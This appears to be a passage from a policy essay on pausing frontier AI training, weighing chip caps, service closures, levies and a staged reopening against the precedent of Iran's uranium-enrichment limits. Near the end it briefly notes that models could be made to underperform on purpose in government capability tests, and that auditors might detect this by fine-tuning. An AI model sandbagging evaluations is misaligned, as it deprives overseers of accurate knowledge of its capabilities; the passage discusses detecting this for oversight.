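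The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with this by limiting the size of the permitted industry. Iran could enrich uranium with about 5,000 centrifuges, down from roughly 19,000 installed before, and could keep up to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. The aim was to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Iran put its surplus centrifuges into monitored storage, where they could serve as spare parts. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

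Applying the same method to AI would mean choosing a breakout time and capping the number of chips so that a training run would take at least that long. With a breakout time of one year and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a country could have no more than about 16,000 H100-equivalents. That cap would end most AI services in any large economy.

Commercial enrichment has the same problem of scale. A plant that fuels one large reactor could instead make enough material for about 20 bombs a year. Iran could accept a small programme because it got the fuel for its only power reactor from Russia. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have had commercial plants for decades without building bombs. Inspectors watch those plants, but the countries also have strong political reasons not to build weapons.

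The precedent of civilian uranium enrichment supports permitting an industry under inspection, even when its equipment could quickly serve a forbidden purpose. But a company that enriches uranium for power stations has no commercial reason to build a bomb, while an AI company would have a commercial reason to resume training, because its shareholders want the next model. Governments that allow inference would be relying on inspection and political commitment, because the chips could quickly be used for training again.

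### What closing the services would cost

Closing AI services would affect far more people than those who train models. More than 11,900 customers, including over half of the Fortune 500, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September. Many have built the models into their own software and would have to replace them or do without. Smaller customers and people with free accounts would lose access too.

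Financial losses would spread beyond the AI companies. According to TechCentral.ie, the International Monetary Fund fears that if AI proves less profitable than expected, share prices will fall, debts will become harder to repay, and promised revenue will never arrive. A long pause might cause some of these problems even if inference were allowed, because share prices depend on better models. But inference would give companies income to pay some of their debts.

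Scher and colleagues accept that even their agreement, which keeps existing services running, would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Hesitant countries would have less reason to join a treaty that closed those services, because they would no longer gain access to AI by joining and would have to give up services their citizens already use.

Closing the services would probably reduce political support for the pause, and this could outweigh the extra delay to a restart. Suppose a pause with services running has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, so that it lasts ten years on average. If closing the services raised that chance to 20 per cent, the average would fall to five years. Even a rise to about 11 per cent would shorten the pause by a year, which may be as much delay as governments could gain by letting engineering teams break up. These probabilities are only illustrative,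 but the comparison favours keeping the services running as long as the chips remain intact.

Income from permitted work could also weaken political support for a pause. Profitable companies can afford to lobby for its end, and customers who rely on AI may press for better models. But closing the services would give the companies an even stronger motive to lobby, and their customers would join them. The case for closure is much stronger if existing models are dangerous to run, since closure would then prevent harm directly.

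### Slowing a restart while services continue

Governments could limit how far the industry grows during a pause. Scher and colleagues would track new chips from the factory to prevent anyone from smuggling them out of monitored facilities, but tracking alone doesn't limit the number of chips. A fleet of 3 million chips that grew 2.6-fold a year would reach about 20 million after two years. A third of those chips could then complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days. If governments capped production to keep the fleet at 3 million, the same run would occupy every chip for more than six months.

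A production cap would limit how ambitious a restart could be, but it wouldn't delay the first run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It would also raise the price of inference if demand kept growing, which would hurt customers and increase the profits of companies that already own chips. Allowing new chips that can only run inference would ease the shortage without adding training capacity.

A stricter rule would forbid owners from replacing chips that wear out. The table shows how long a fleet of 3 million chips would take to become too small for each run, assuming a fixed share fails every year.

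| Chips lost each year | Too small for 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days | Too small for 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 years | 36 years |
| 20% | 7 years | 17 years |

Wear alone is too slow to protect a ten-year pause, especially as better algorithms would reduce the number of chips a training run needs. Services would get worse every year, so governments would face growing pressure to drop the rule. Owners might also run their chips more gently to make them last. A better version of the rule would let owners replace worn-out chips with inference-only ones once those were available.

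Levies could take some of the income that would otherwise pay for a restart. A levy of 20 per cent on revenue would raise about $24 billion from Anthropic in the high case, leaving less than $3 billion before salaries. In the low case, it would add to the company's losses. A levy wouldn't reduce existing savings, which are already large enough to pay for a training run, and companies could pass part of it on to customers. A government that collected $24 billion a year from AI services would also have its own reason to protect the industry.

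A yearly charge on each training-capable chip would be better targeted. Owners of chips that serve customers could earn enough to cover it, while owners of idle chips would have a reason to scrap them. Governments could use the proceeds to pay inspectors and to buy and destroy surplus chips and fast switches. The charge would have to apply to sealed chips too, or owners would avoid it by sealing their chips until the pause ended.

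Governments that end a pause by agreement could control the speed of a restart by reopening in stages. For example, they could raise the ceiling on training tenfold each year, starting with an increase from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. Developers couldn't legally attempt a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP until the third increase, however many chips they had. Inspectors could test the models from each stage before allowing the next. Companies would also have much less reason to hoard chips for the day the pause ends, because the largest runs would still be years away.

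The AI Futures Project's plan could provide part of the schedule. It starts by allowing only inference, then moves to fixed shares of computing, and government tests of AI capabilities guide further changes. The project suggests using a combined measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some tests kept private so that companies can't prepare for them. Companies might still make their models perform badly on purpose, but the project thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the models on AI research tasks and reviewing how the companies trained them.

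A staged reopening would need a cap on the size of each training run as well as a limit on the share of computing used for training, because a small share of a large fleet can still complete a large run quickly. In a fleet of 3 million H100-equivalents, the 5 per cent that the plan leaves for unrestricted work is 150,000, enough to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 39 days.

None of these schedules would bind a country that left the agreement. Its government could cancel the levies, lift the training ceiling and order engineers back to work that same day. Only physical measures taken during the pause, such as scrapping fast switches and surplus chips, would still slow it down.
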